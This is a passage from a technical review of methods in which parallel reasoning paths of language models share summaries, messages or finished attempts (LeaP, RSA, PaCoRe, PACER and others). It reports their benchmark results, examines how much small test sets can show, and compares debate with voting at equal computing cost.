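For the 14B model, LeaP raised average accuracy by 7.6 points and voted accuracy by 1.1. For the 1.5B model, average accuracy rose by 2.1 points but voted accuracy fell by 1.1. The 14B model's voted accuracy without exchange (66.67%) was higher than the average accuracy of its paths with LeaP (60.90%). For this model, LeaP mostly moved dissenting paths to answers that the vote would have chosen anyway.

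The vote's accuracy improved more on GPQA Diamond. With four summaries and dispersed routing, it rose from 50.00% to 58.59% for the 7B model, from 55.05% to 59.60% for the 14B model and from 60.61% to 63.64% for QwQ-32B. Luo and colleagues suggest that these questions need factual knowledge as well as reasoning, so a summary can supply a fact that a path lacked. Each vote also counted eight answers instead of 32, so a few changed answers could more easily alter the result.

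To train LeaP-T, the researchers had a 32B distilled model solve about 1,000 older AIME problems with LeaP, kept the correct responses with short enough summaries, and trained the smaller models to reproduce them. As a control, they trained models on the 32B model's ordinary responses. At 14B, LeaP-T had almost the same average accuracy as untrained LeaP (61.08% against 60.90%) but higher majority-vote accuracy (71.11% against 67.78%). Part of that gain may come from the extra training alone, since the control reached 68.89% without exchange.

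### What 10 to 30 problems can establish

These differences in the vote amount to only one to three problems. The three mathematics tests have 70 problems in total, and the mean gives each AIMO problem three times the weight of an AIME problem. LeaP's gain of 1.1 points for the 14B model is one extra AIME 2024 problem, and the 1.5B model's loss is also one problem. The 7B model's gain is two problems in the table above, but its AIME 2024 vote is one problem lower in another table in *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*. Compared with the control with the same amount of training, LeaP-T gained two problems each for the 1.5B and 14B models and three for the 7B model.

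If exchange had no real effect, each problem on which the vote changed between right and wrong would be as likely to move one way as the other. Five such problems would all change in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time, and six would do so about 3% of the time. Showing an improvement at the usual 5% threshold would therefore take at least six changes, all for the better, and six problems is 20 points on a single AIME edition. A test of this size can detect only a very large effect on the vote, and these results leave open whether LeaP has a small positive effect, a small negative one or none.

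The gains in average accuracy are based on more data, since 32 paths on each of 30 problems give 960 answers. But under LeaP those answers are not independent. If one path finds the solution early and its summary spreads, many others may become correct together, and this might not happen on another run. The evidence that average accuracy rises is still fairly good because all three models improved on all four tests, but the evidence for the size of the rise on any one test is much weaker.

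### Interval, number of summaries and timing

Luo and colleagues found that more frequent exchange raised scores on AIME 2024. They shared two summaries per pause and varied the interval T between 2,048 and 6,144 tokens. The 7B model scored 64.48% at the shortest interval and 53.44% at the longest, while the 14B model scored 73.96% and 69.38%. At the shortest interval, the untrained 7B model roughly matched the 64.38% reported for its LeaP-T version, though frequent pauses also used more tokens.

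The 14B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steeply as the number of summaries per pause (k) went from one to four, then fell and fluctuated up to 16. At the full 256 tokens each, four summaries come to 1,024 tokens and 16 come to 4,096, about as much as the path itself wrote between pauses in that test. The choice of four may be partly due to luck, because the researchers compared these settings on AIME 2024, which is also one of the main tests.

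The paths also needed to differ from one another. At a sampling temperature of 0.3 or below, accuracy was about 71%, close to the result when the 14B model's paths received summaries only from similar paths. Accuracy also dropped at temperatures of 0.9 and above, probably because the reasoning became less coherent.

The clearest test of timing allowed a single exchange. The 14B model scored 64.47% on AIME 2024 with no exchange, 66.25% with one after 2,000 tokens, 69.48% with one after 4,000 and 65.33% with a late one. Very early summaries may contain little information, while late ones reach paths whose answers are already fixed. On AIME 2025, however, a single early exchange lowered the score from 48.64% to 47.29%.

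Luo and colleagues also had GPT-4o label how QwQ-32B's paths reacted to their peers at each pause. Paths that disagreed with their peers and then changed course made up 13% of cases after 4,000 tokens, 18% after 8,000 and 6% after 24,000. Some of the decline from 18% to 6% is probably because paths still running after 24,000 tokens tend to be on the hardest problems, where peers' summaries are less likely to be convincing.

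### Problem difficulty and bad peers

To test whether LeaP helps only on easy problems, the researchers grouped the AIME 2024 problems by how many of 32 independent paths had solved each one, from none to all 32. They report that LeaP improved accuracy at every level, even on problems that none of those paths had solved.

The middle groups give a fairer picture of the effect than the groups at either end. A group that starts at zero can only improve, and some of that improvement could occur without peers. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 32 attempts will all fail in about half of all runs, and a second run without peers would often produce a correct answer. A group that starts at 32 out of 32 has no room to improve.

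Luo and colleagues also tested whether bad peers make each other's answers worse. For each of ten problems, they started 16 paths from the first 30% of earlier traces by the 14B model and varied how many of those traces had ended correctly. When none had, average accuracy was 28.75% without exchange (46 of 160 answers) and 41.88% with LeaP (67 of 160). When 43% of the beginnings came from correct traces, LeaP did better than independent paths that all began from correct traces.

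LeaP made a real gain despite having "no good beginnings". But more than a quarter of the independent paths recovered on their own, so some LeaP paths would have recovered too and sent their peers correct summaries. Testing the effect of false messages requires controlling what the receiver reads, as experiments with planted messages do.

The claim that LeaP rarely spoils correct reasoning rests mainly on one problem, number 11 of AIME 2024. QwQ-32B answered it correctly on 8 of 32 independent attempts, and on 20 of 32 paths with LeaP. In the LeaP run, 13 paths went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong. But only the other seven correct paths had been right beforehand and could have been spoiled. Even if we treat those seven as independent, seeing none spoiled is compatible with a true rate of harmful revision as high as 35%. The 13 wrong-to-right changes are more persuasive,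 and they moved the correct answer from a minority of paths to a majority.

### Sharing through the model's internals

Later schemes changed both what paths share and how they share it. The closest to LeaP is *Share More, Search Less* (2026), in which a model extracts short findings from each path, such as constraints, counterexamples and useful checks. A program adds these findings to a common pool, dropping any that mean nearly the same as one already there, and every path receives the same pool before its next step. Comparing meanings avoids the main weakness of LeaP's similarity formula, but giving every path the same material could make their errors more alike.

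Other designers do without written summaries. In *Group Think* (2025), each trace can attend to every token the others have written so far. Attention, the operation by which a language model uses earlier tokens to compute the next one, normally stays within one trace. Bridge, the method Dong, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2025) present in *Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations*, adds small layers through which parallel traces share their internal states at each step. On seven mathematics tests, a 7B model averaged 33.55% before training, 37.75% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 39.40% when Bridge was added. Dong and colleagues describe the extra 1.65 points as a 39% larger improvement.

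Training can account for most of the gain in such schemes. In *LaneRoPE*, Cesa, Hehn and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of training from that of exchange by training a 7B model to use attention between traces, then testing it with the links on and off. Every score came from a vote over four answers. The original model scored 52.1% across four mathematics tests. The trained model scored 63.0% when its four traces ran separately and 64.1% when they could read one another, so about 11 of the 12 points gained came without any exchange at test time. A 1.5B model did slightly worse with linked traces (51.3%) than with separate ones (52.4%).

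Cesa and colleagues also tested Hogwild!, an existing scheme that links traces without training, and found that it lowered the 1.5B model's score from 43.5% to 27.2%. They caution that the method may do better under other conditions, because they used a different model from the one its designers used and limited each answer to 4,096 tokens.

*LACE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets four reasoning traces attend to one another and has the model choose among them. Small added layers pass information between the traces, and a learned gate controls how much each trace receives. Training rewards the model when the traces it marks as successful are correct, with a bonus when the traces use different methods. The model must mark exactly one trace as the best, and that trace supplies the answer.

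| Model and test | One independent answer | Vote over independent answers | LACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 8.3% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 8.3% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, LiveBench | 14.6% | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 12.5% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, LiveBench | 25.6% | 28.0% | 33.0% |

LACE beat the vote in every row. On the AIME tests it led by one to three problems, and all the scores are far below those of current models. The 4B model's result on LiveBench, a broader set of reasoning questions, is more reliable than the AIME results because it does not depend on one or two problems.

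It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from traces helping each other. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the self-assessment step from the 4B model, its four traces averaged only 7.5% on AIME 2024, below the 12.5% for independent answers, so that model's advantage seems to come from picking the right trace. By contrast, the traces of a preliminary 8B version averaged 27.5%, against 10.8% for a model trained without exchange, but the trace it marked as best was right only 16.7% of the time. The added layers need little extra arithmetic, but with four traces they made each generation step 31% to 39% slower.

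### Threads that divide the work

In the schemes described so far, every path attempts the whole question. In *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) instead divide the question among threads, which are separate runs of one model. These threads are peers in a looser sense, since each works on its own part. A thread can write four commands: spawn creates new threads, send delivers a message to named threads, receive waits for messages, and stop ends the thread.

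Their main test was Sudoku. One thread handles each cell and works out which values are still possible. If only one remains, it sends that value to the threads for cells in the same row, column or block, and stops. Otherwise it waits for more messages. A 25 × 25 puzzle has 625 threads, and each exchanges messages with 64 others.

The saving comes from what each thread doesn't have to read. Suppose a task takes R rounds with N threads, and each thread needs messages of up to M tokens from k others per round. If the amount each thread writes is in proportion to what it receives, the longest text any run must handle grows as follows:

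- RNkM when one trace does all the work
- RNM when a central thread collects every result and starts new threads each round
- RkM when threads message each other directly

Central collection therefore needs about N/k times as much room as direct messages, and this ratio is large when each thread depends on only a few others.

A model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on this procedure, solved 72% of the 25 × 25 puzzles. GPT-5 Pro, without tools, solved 4 of 20. All the puzzles could be solved by repeatedly filling in cells that had only one possible value, and Liu and colleagues had trained their model on that method, so they do not present this as a direct comparison. The result shows that messages can greatly extend what a small model can do when a task splits into known parts.

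In tests with questions about very long documents, each thread read one portion, and models used the commands with only a prompt to guide them. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 37.8% with direct messages and 29.7% under a scheme in which threads report once and then disappear. A stronger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored almost the same under both schemes (46.5% and 46.7%), but direct messages cut its average time from 224 to 102 seconds. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that each thread must message the right threads at the right time, which is harder in open-ended tasks than in Sudoku. In a competition problem, for example, no one can tell at the start which path will need which idea.

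### Asking a peer only when needed

LeaP shares summaries on a fixed schedule, whether or not a path needs them. *Ask on Demand* (2026) instead lets agents request information when they get stuck. Its three agents, which are models that take actions in software, attempt the same task in separate copies of the environment. Each request states the information the agent needs, the information it already has and the decision that depends on the answer. A small model called the gate approves or rejects the request. If the gate approves it, a keyword search finds the peer with the most relevant records, and that peer's model writes a reply with exact excerpts from those records.

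The gate learns from paired trials. A program restores the team to the moment of a request and continues the task twice, once with the request approved and the message sent, and once with the request rejected. It repeats this for five to 20 pairs. The gate then trains to approve requests that improved the team's final result, or left it unchanged and saved tokens.

The tests were AppWorld, in which agents carry out tasks across several apps, and WebShop, in which they find and buy products. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

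| Scheme | AppWorld, 35B model | AppWorld, 4B model | WebShop, 35B model | WebShop, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 53.89 | 27.50 | 42.50 | 27.17 |
| Sharing at regular intervals | 54.72 | 24.72 | 42.67 | 29.67 |
| Ask on Demand | 62.78 | 31.11 | 45.50 | 32.33 |

Sharing at regular intervals, the closest of these schemes to LeaP, clearly helped in only one of the four settings and did worse than no sharing in another. Asking on demand improved results in all four and always used fewer tokens than regular sharing. AppWorld scores varied by several points between runs, so the size of the nine-point gain there is uncertain.

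Much of the benefit came from selecting which requests to send and which peer should receive them. The 35B model's agents completed 62.78% of the AppWorld tasks when the trained gate filtered their requests, but 56.67% when they could send every request they wrote. When approved requests went to a random peer, the agents completed 58.33%. None of the tests involved mathematics, where a peer is more likely to offer an argument that needs checking than a fact about how an app works.

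Choosing which agent's result to submit mattered even more than communication between the agents. The team submits the result of whichever agent reports the most confidence. On AppWorld, the independent 35B agents would have completed 67.22% of tasks if the best of their three results had always been submitted. That is 13 points more than they achieved, while communication added nine points.

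## Benchmark tests by designers: new answers written from finished attempts

Synthesis starts after several attempts at a question have finished, which is later than LeaP's exchange of summaries. Unlike a debater, the model that writes the new answer usually has no earlier answer of its own to defend.

### What a vote cannot do

A vote counts only final answers, but a model that reads the attempts can also use the reasoning in them. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a small Qwen model read four attempts to add up the divisors of 9! (362,880) that end in the digit 1.

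The observation that no multiple of 5 can end in 1 appeared in all four attempts, but the same observation about even numbers appeared only in the fourth. Of the number's 160 divisors, 80 are not multiples of 5, and excluding even numbers reduces those 80 to 10. The new solution used the fourth attempt's observation and a factorization formula named only in the second, then set out the ten remaining divisors in a table, which none of the attempts had done. Three of the ten end in 1 (1, 21 and 81), and their sum is the answer, 103.

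A model that reads the working can also choose an answer that only a minority of drafts reached. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) examines four AIME 2024 problems that Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to miss. On one of them, only 3 of 32 first drafts were correct, yet the answer written after several rounds of reading drafts was correct in 10 of 16 runs. A vote over those drafts would have failed unless the 29 wrong answers were very scattered. On another problem, 3 of 32 first drafts were again correct, but only 3 of 16 final answers were, so the model must also recognize a correct draft when it reads one.

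### Recursive Self-Aggregation

Venkatraman and colleagues' method, Recursive Self-Aggregation (RSA), borrows its structure from evolutionary algorithms, but nothing outside the model scores the solutions. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question N times independently. These solutions are the population.
2. For each new solution, a program draws K solutions at random from the population.
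3. The model reads the question and those K solutions, and writes an improved one.
4. When there are N new solutions, they replace the old population, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
5. After a fixed number of cycles, the program returns one solution from the last population, chosen at random or by vote.

Here is an invented example of one cycle with N = 4 and K = 2. A school buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils, gives away a quarter of the pencils and loses 9. That leaves 144 − 36 − 9 = 99 pencils, but all four attempts go wrong.

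| Attempt | Mistake | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Keeps only a quarter of the pencils | 27 |
| B | Works out 6 × 24 as 124 | 84 |
| C | Same as A | 27 |
| D | Forgets the lost pencils | 108 |

A vote returns 27. Suppose the program draws the pairs A and B, A and C, B and D, and C and D. The model can combine the correct total of 144 and the correct way to handle the quarter from A and B to reach 99. B and D also contain all the right steps between them, so it can reach 99 again. A and C share their mistake, so the model repeats 27. It could reach 99 from C and D too, but suppose it follows D and answers 108. The new population is 99, 27, 99 and 108, and five of the six pairs the program could draw next include a correct solution.

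The random draws also let a rare correct solution spread. With N = 16 and K = 4, a single correct solution is drawn for an average of four of the 16 new solutions. If the model recognized it every time, about four solutions would be correct after one cycle and about 12 after the next. If the model instead followed the most common of the four answers drawn, and the wrong ones agreed, the correct solution would disappear in the first cycle.

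Venkatraman and colleagues tested RSA mainly on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with a population of 16 solutions, four read at a time, and ten steps. They compared it with a vote over 160 independent answers. All figures in the table below are percentages. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, Reasoning Gym is a collection of generated puzzles, and SuperGPQA is a graduate-level multiple-choice test.

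| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Reasoning Gym games | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 43.91 | 27.17 | 53.88 | 41.85 |
| One solution, refined repeatedly | 53.33 | 39.17 | 65.50 | 43.5 |
| One synthesis from four attempts | 56.51 | 36.15 | 65.21 | 45.91 |
| Vote over 160 answers | 68.33 | 35.00 | 65.15 | 48.2 |
| RSA | 73.18 | 47.55 | 68.98 | 47.39 |

RSA beat a vote over the same number of samples on every test in the table except SuperGPQA. Its lead, averaged over four runs, was about one and a half problems on AIME and nearly four on HMMT. Venkatraman and colleagues picked the final solution at random from the last population, so the RSA figures are average accuracies, and a vote over that population might have scored higher. However, they matched the number of solutions written, not the number of tokens. For each rewrite, the model also has to read four solutions of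 up to 8,192 tokens each, which voting does not require.

Reading two solutions instead of one brought the largest improvement, and reading more than three added little on most tasks. The method also worked with a much stronger model. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.78% to 59.31% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. That experiment compared the method with a single answer and with repeated refinement of one solution, but did not test voting.

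### Parallel-Distill-Refine

RSA passes on whole solutions, so the model's input grows with each solution included. Parallel-Distill-Refine, a scheme by Madaan and colleagues, sets a fixed limit on how much text passes from one round to the next. In each round, the model writes several drafts in parallel, then condenses them into a short text that records agreements, contradictions, intermediate results and open questions. The next round's drafts start from only the question and this text, and the last round produces a single answer. A typical run has 16 drafts, then eight, then four.

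In some versions, the model passes on a few selected drafts instead of a summary. At the largest budget, o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, scored 83.54% on AIME 2025 with a written summary of all the drafts and 72.08% with two drafts that a program picked at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87.71% and 79.58%, respectively. Two drafts picked at random can easily include none of the few correct ones.

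Madaan and colleagues compared their scheme with one long reasoning trace and with repeated refinement of a single solution. The scores below are o3-mini's averages over 16 runs, at about 49,000 tokens.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One long trace | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| Repeated refinement | 81.5% | 77.1% |
| Parallel-Distill-Refine | 86.7% | 82.9% |

The 49,000 figure covers only tokens on the path that leads to the final answer. It excludes parallel drafts off that path, so it roughly measures how long a user waits, not how much computing the method needs. In one comparison, both methods used 442,000 tokens in total. At that budget, the parallel drafts saved time but made almost no difference to accuracy. Repeated refinement scored 90.4% on AIME 2024 with a longest path of 442,000 tokens, while Parallel-Distill-Refine scored 90.6% with a longest path of 172,000.

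The baselines did not include a vote, so the results do not show whether reading the drafts works better than voting on their answers. This is a serious gap because voting did well against the other methods compared with RSA on AIME.

### PaCoRe: passing on conclusions without the reasoning

*PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the messages more simply. A program keeps the conclusion at the end of each attempt and discards the working. In the largest configuration, the model writes 32 attempts, reads their conclusions and writes four new attempts, then reads the conclusions of those four and writes the final answer.

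The saving in tokens is large because a single attempt by their 8-billion-parameter model uses about 50,000 tokens on competition mathematics. Thirty-two full attempts would total about 1.6 million tokens, far more than the 131,072 the researchers allowed for one sequence. When they passed full attempts along anyway, accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew.

Before special training, the model used these messages poorly. On mathematics problems with short answers, such models tend to pick the most common answer. On programming problems, Hu and colleagues found that the model often ignored the messages and started from scratch, which they call "reasoning solipsism".

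Hu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the synthesis step itself. The model reads 16 to 24 stored conclusions for a problem, writes an answer, and earns a reward if the answer is correct. For mathematics, they kept a problem only if one to eight of its 24 stored answers were correct. A later stage kept only the problems that a partly trained model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. This selection makes copying the majority a poor strategy, although voting could still solve some of the remaining problems, because eight matching correct answers can win a vote when the 16 wrong ones are scattered.

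The comparison with voting is unusually informative because it includes votes from the model both before and after this training. IMO-AnswerBench contains olympiad problems with short answers, and Apex is a set of extremely hard competition problems.

| Test | Vote over 16, original model | Vote over 16, trained model | PaCoRe, 16 attempts | PaCoRe, 32 then 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 88.5% | 89.1% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
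| HMMT 2025 | 85.9% | 88.7% | 92.9% | 94.5% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 72.1% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 78.4% |
| Apex | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 2.3% |

With 16 attempts, PaCoRe beat a vote over 16 samples from the same trained model on all four tests, and on HMMT it used almost the same number of tokens (869,000 against 858,000). Using the original model as the baseline would overstate the benefit of synthesis. On IMO-AnswerBench, PaCoRe leads the original model's vote by 5.2 points but the trained model's vote by only 1.4, so most of the 5.2-point lead came from having a better model.

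Adding votes did not close the gap on HMMT. A vote over 256 answers from the trained model reached 91.7% with about 14 million tokens per problem, while the largest PaCoRe configuration reached 94.5% with 1.8 million. Among these schemes, this comparison is the best evidence that synthesis adds something beyond voting, because it accounts for both training and token count.

### PACER: one revision after a short digest

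*A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents PACER, which combines synthesis with voting. PACER filters out some attempts early, has the model revise the answer from each remaining attempt once, and then takes a vote among the revised answers.

The software starts 256 attempts. It lets the first 64 finish and uses the model's token probabilities to measure each one's lowest confidence. The most confident tenth set a threshold, and the software abandons any later attempt as soon as its confidence drops below that threshold. About 20 to 25 of the later attempts usually remain, along with the few from the first batch that meet the threshold.

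A program then builds a digest of the leading answers. For each answer, it gives the amount of support and an excerpt from the most confident attempt that reached it, cut off at a fixed length. The model rereads each surviving attempt alongside the digest, and either keeps the answer or changes it. In the final vote, attempts that were more confident at the start count for more. (The printed formula makes these weights negative, so that extra supporters would lower an answer's total. The experiments presumably used positive ones.)

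One published example is an AIME 2025 problem that asks for the sum of the three values of k for which a function reaches its minimum at exactly two positive points. The first answer was 188, the sum of the function's other roots, 18, 72 and 98. After reading the digest, the model rejected those values and gave 8 + 32 + 200 = 240, which is correct. Its stated reason for rejecting them was that the function's minimum would be 0, reached at three points, but this is wrong because with k = 18 the function is negative between x = 72 and x = 98. The model also gave the new values without deriving them, so it may have adopted a peer's answer without checking it.

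The table shows problems solved out of 30. BRUMO is the Brown University Math Olympiad. The middle column gives results from the same filtered attempts as PACER, but without revision.

| Model and test | Vote over 256 | Filtered vote | PACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, AIME 2025 | 24 | 26 | 27 |
| DeepSeek, BRUMO 2025 | 28 | 28 | 29 |
| DeepSeek, HMMT 2025 | 21 | 23 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 27 | 27 | 29 |
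| GPT-OSS-120B, BRUMO 2025 | 27 | 26 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 25 | 25 | 28 |

PACER beat the full vote in five rows and tied it in the sixth, although it abandoned most of its attempts early. Across all six rows, it solved 163 of 180 problems, compared with 155 for the filtered vote and 152 for the full vote. The revision step therefore accounts for eight of the 11 problems PACER gained over the full vote. Each row has only 30 problems, so none is conclusive on its own, but PACER never did worse than either vote.

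It is less clear that the digest produced the extra correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also had the model revise its answers without seeing the digest, which amounts to a no-peer control. They report that the digest cut the tokens spent on revision by about 17% to 28% "while maintaining accuracy". If accuracy was about the same with and without the digest, the extra correct answers may have come from revision alone.

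### How much comes from rereading a single attempt

*Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a reason to take that possibility seriously. In its method, the model solves a problem, then repeatedly reads its latest complete solution and solves the problem again. The prompt describes the solution as "a previous attempt", doesn't indicate whether it is correct, and includes an instruction to solve the problem independently. The model reads only one earlier solution at a time, so it cannot combine different attempts.

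This raised Qwen3-8B's mean score on five mathematics competitions from 60.10% to 66.31%, and Qwen3-4B's from 55.76% to 64.33%. Wu and colleagues report that it also beat self-consistency while generating 68.6% fewer tokens.

In RSA's tests, by contrast, the largest gain came from going from one solution to two. The prompts may explain some of the difference. RSA's single-solution baseline told the model to look for errors, which can lead it to change correct answers, whereas Wu and colleagues deliberately avoided asking for corrections. A fair test of synthesis would therefore compare it with both a vote and a well-worded prompt for rereading one attempt.

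### Training models to synthesize

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model is given only the question, so it may never have had to deal with conflicting solutions. Venkatraman and colleagues tested whether this matters by training two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on mathematics problems and puzzles. One version was trained on questions alone. For the other, half of the prompts also included four candidate solutions written by the original model.

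They then ran all three models with RSA on five tasks. The version trained only on questions did worse than the original model on four of them. The version trained with candidate solutions beat the question-only version on all five tasks and the original on all but AIME 2025. It improved considerably on programming problems, even though its training set contained none.

Madaan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model, in which ordinary training did not cause this harm. Each table cell gives the model's average accuracy with one long trace, then its accuracy with Parallel-Distill-Refine.

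| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.50 → 62.92 | 35.00 → 47.50 |
| Ordinary | 67.50 → 75.83 | 59.58 → 65.83 |
| Half ordinary, half synthesis | 69.58 → 79.17 | 57.50 → 67.50 |
| Ordinary, then half and half | 70.00 → 80.83 | 61.25 → 70.42 |

Ordinary training raised the scores with the scheme by 13 points on AIME 2024 and 18 on AIME 2025. But it raised the scores without it even more, so the benefit of synthesis shrank from 15.4 points to 8.3 on AIME 2024 and from 12.5 to 6.3 on AIME 2025. The two experiments probably differ because they started from different kinds of model. Madaan and colleagues' model had only learned to imitate another model's solutions and still had a lot to gain from any reinforcement learning, whereas Venkatraman and colleagues started from a finished model. Both found that practice at synthesis helped. The last row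 of the table also reflects extra training, which may account for part of its lead.

Other researchers have trained models for synthesis in different ways. *Learning to Refine* (2025) introduced Generative Self-Refinement, in which a model learns synthesis from a stronger teacher, as Venkatraman and colleagues note. AggLM, another 2025 method, uses reinforcement learning for a single round of synthesis. A 1.7-billion-parameter AggLM model scored 32.1% on HMMT 2025 with eight attempts, and a model of the same size that Hu and colleagues trained with their own method scored 35.2%.

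Wu and colleagues also train the model on its own rereadings of the test questions, without the correct answers. Qwen3-8B then averaged 72.24% on the five competitions, against 67.58% for the best competing method that used votes in both training and answering. Because the model is trained on the same questions it is scored on, these figures don't show how well it would do on new ones.

### When every attempt is wrong

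In the pencil example, the model built a correct solution from four wrong ones. Real models also do this, but not often. Hu and colleagues tracked how often their model gave a correct answer when every message it read was wrong. The rate rose during training for both mathematics and programming, but stayed below 10%. Some of these correct answers may have had nothing to do with the messages, because a fresh attempt can succeed where 16 others failed.

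RSA's results suggest the same limit. On the mathematics tests, the share of problems with at least one correct solution in the population stayed roughly level between steps, while average accuracy rose towards it. RSA was therefore mostly spreading correct solutions the model had already found. Madaan and colleagues examined four hard problems. Two had no correct draft among the first 32, and the final answer was wrong in all 16 runs on both.

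Wrong attempts can also make the next answer worse. When Madaan and colleagues passed only incorrect drafts to the next round, accuracy fell sharply at every budget they tried. It fell much further for o3-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they attribute to o3-mini being worse at checking its input. The prompt instructed both models to treat the drafts as unverified, so they could have ignored them and solved the problem from scratch.

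### Loss of variety over rounds

Repeated synthesis makes the attempts more alike, which helps only if they converge on the right answer. Venkatraman and colleagues measured variety on AIME 2025 by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the distances between solutions. Variety rose sharply after the first rewrite and then declined steadily. It ended lower when the model read more solutions at a time or when the population of solutions was smaller.

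On some programming problems, this convergence eliminated every correct program from the population. The share of problems with at least one correct program fell by 6% to 8% over the steps. Average accuracy still rose, because correct programs spread on many more problems than they disappeared from. On a set of pattern-recognition puzzles, however, average accuracy began to fall after five steps.

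A larger population preserves more variety, but good solutions need more steps to spread through it, unless the model reads more solutions at a time. Increasing the population from 16 to 32 with the other settings fixed slightly lowered the score on AIME 2025. PACER avoids repeated convergence by stopping after one revision. Parallel-Distill-Refine can give each new draft a different random selection to read, though random selection scored worse than a summary in most of its tests.

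Models can also be trained to vary their attempts from the start. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, point out that rewarding each parallel attempt separately doesn't encourage a model to make them different. Their method, ParaGator, rewards a group of attempts when at least one is correct, and rewards the synthesis step only when its final answer is correct. An unusual approach that often fails can therefore be worth trying if it sometimes succeeds where the others don't. Aggarwal and colleagues report that ParaGator outperformed existing parallel reasoning methods on competition mathematics and science problems.

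## Comparisons at equal computing cost

A debate's lead over a single answer may disappear when a vote gets a similar budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reports a clear case with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU-Pro. One answer scored 40.8% and a debate scored 56.7%, a gain of 16 points. But a vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used fewer tokens than the debate. (PACE is a set of rules for comparisons of this kind and has no connection with the PACER scheme.)

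### What researchers can hold equal

PACE lists six things a comparison can hold equal: independent samples, total tokens, thinking tokens, money, time and calls to outside tools. No comparison can equalize all six, because voting and debate use them in different proportions. In tests in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), debates generated about as many tokens as a vote over the same number of answers. But they took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the copies of the model also had to read each other's work.

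Matching total tokens counts what the models read from each other, but it treats a token read as equal to a token written. Models process their input in parallel and write one token at a time, so reading is faster, and providers usually charge less for it. A vote with the same total tokens as a debate therefore tends to cost more and use more computing time. However, the samples for a vote can all run at once, while each round of a debate has to wait for the previous one.

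A fair comparison between a vote and a debate doesn't always require equal computing budgets. If the vote uses less computing and scores at least as well, the debate's extra computing was not worthwhile. But if the debate scores higher, we can credit it with the gain only if the vote had at least as much computing.

PACE gives a formula for the number of independent samples that use as many tokens as a debate:

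k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here K is the number of copies, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes, with the prompt making up the rest. The first term counts the answers written. The second accounts for reading, since each copy reads K − 1 answers in every round after the first.

Suppose five copies debate for two rounds, with a prompt of 100 tokens and answers of 400, so that r = 0.8. The ten answers and their prompts take 5,000 tokens. In the second round, each copy also reads the other four copies' answers, which adds 8,000 tokens. The total of 13,000 tokens equals 26 independent samples of 500 tokens each, so a baseline that votes over five or ten answers uses far fewer tokens than the debate. If each copy also rereads its own first answer, as in the original protocol, the debate uses as many tokens as 30 samples.

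These figures depend heavily on r. For five copies and three rounds, the formula gives 47 samples at r = 0.8, but the debate in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment used only as many tokens as 22 samples. Counting the tokens a debate uses is safer than assuming a value for r.

An early study, *Should We Be Going MAD?* (Smit et al., 2024), compared several debate strategies with sampled baselines. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted the debate systems ahead in only 21% of the comparisons. Another early test gave debate and voting the same number of answers on GSM8K, and debate did not beat voting.

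### Voting on a debate's own first answers

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares a vote taken after debate with a baseline that uses as little computation as possible, a vote on the answers that five copies of a model gave before any exchange. The table gives accuracy in percent for two models, with debate scores after two rounds in which every copy read all the others' responses.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: one answer | Debate | Vote | Llama-3.1-8B: one answer | Debate | Vote |
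|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
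| HH-RLHF (predicting which reply people preferred) | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
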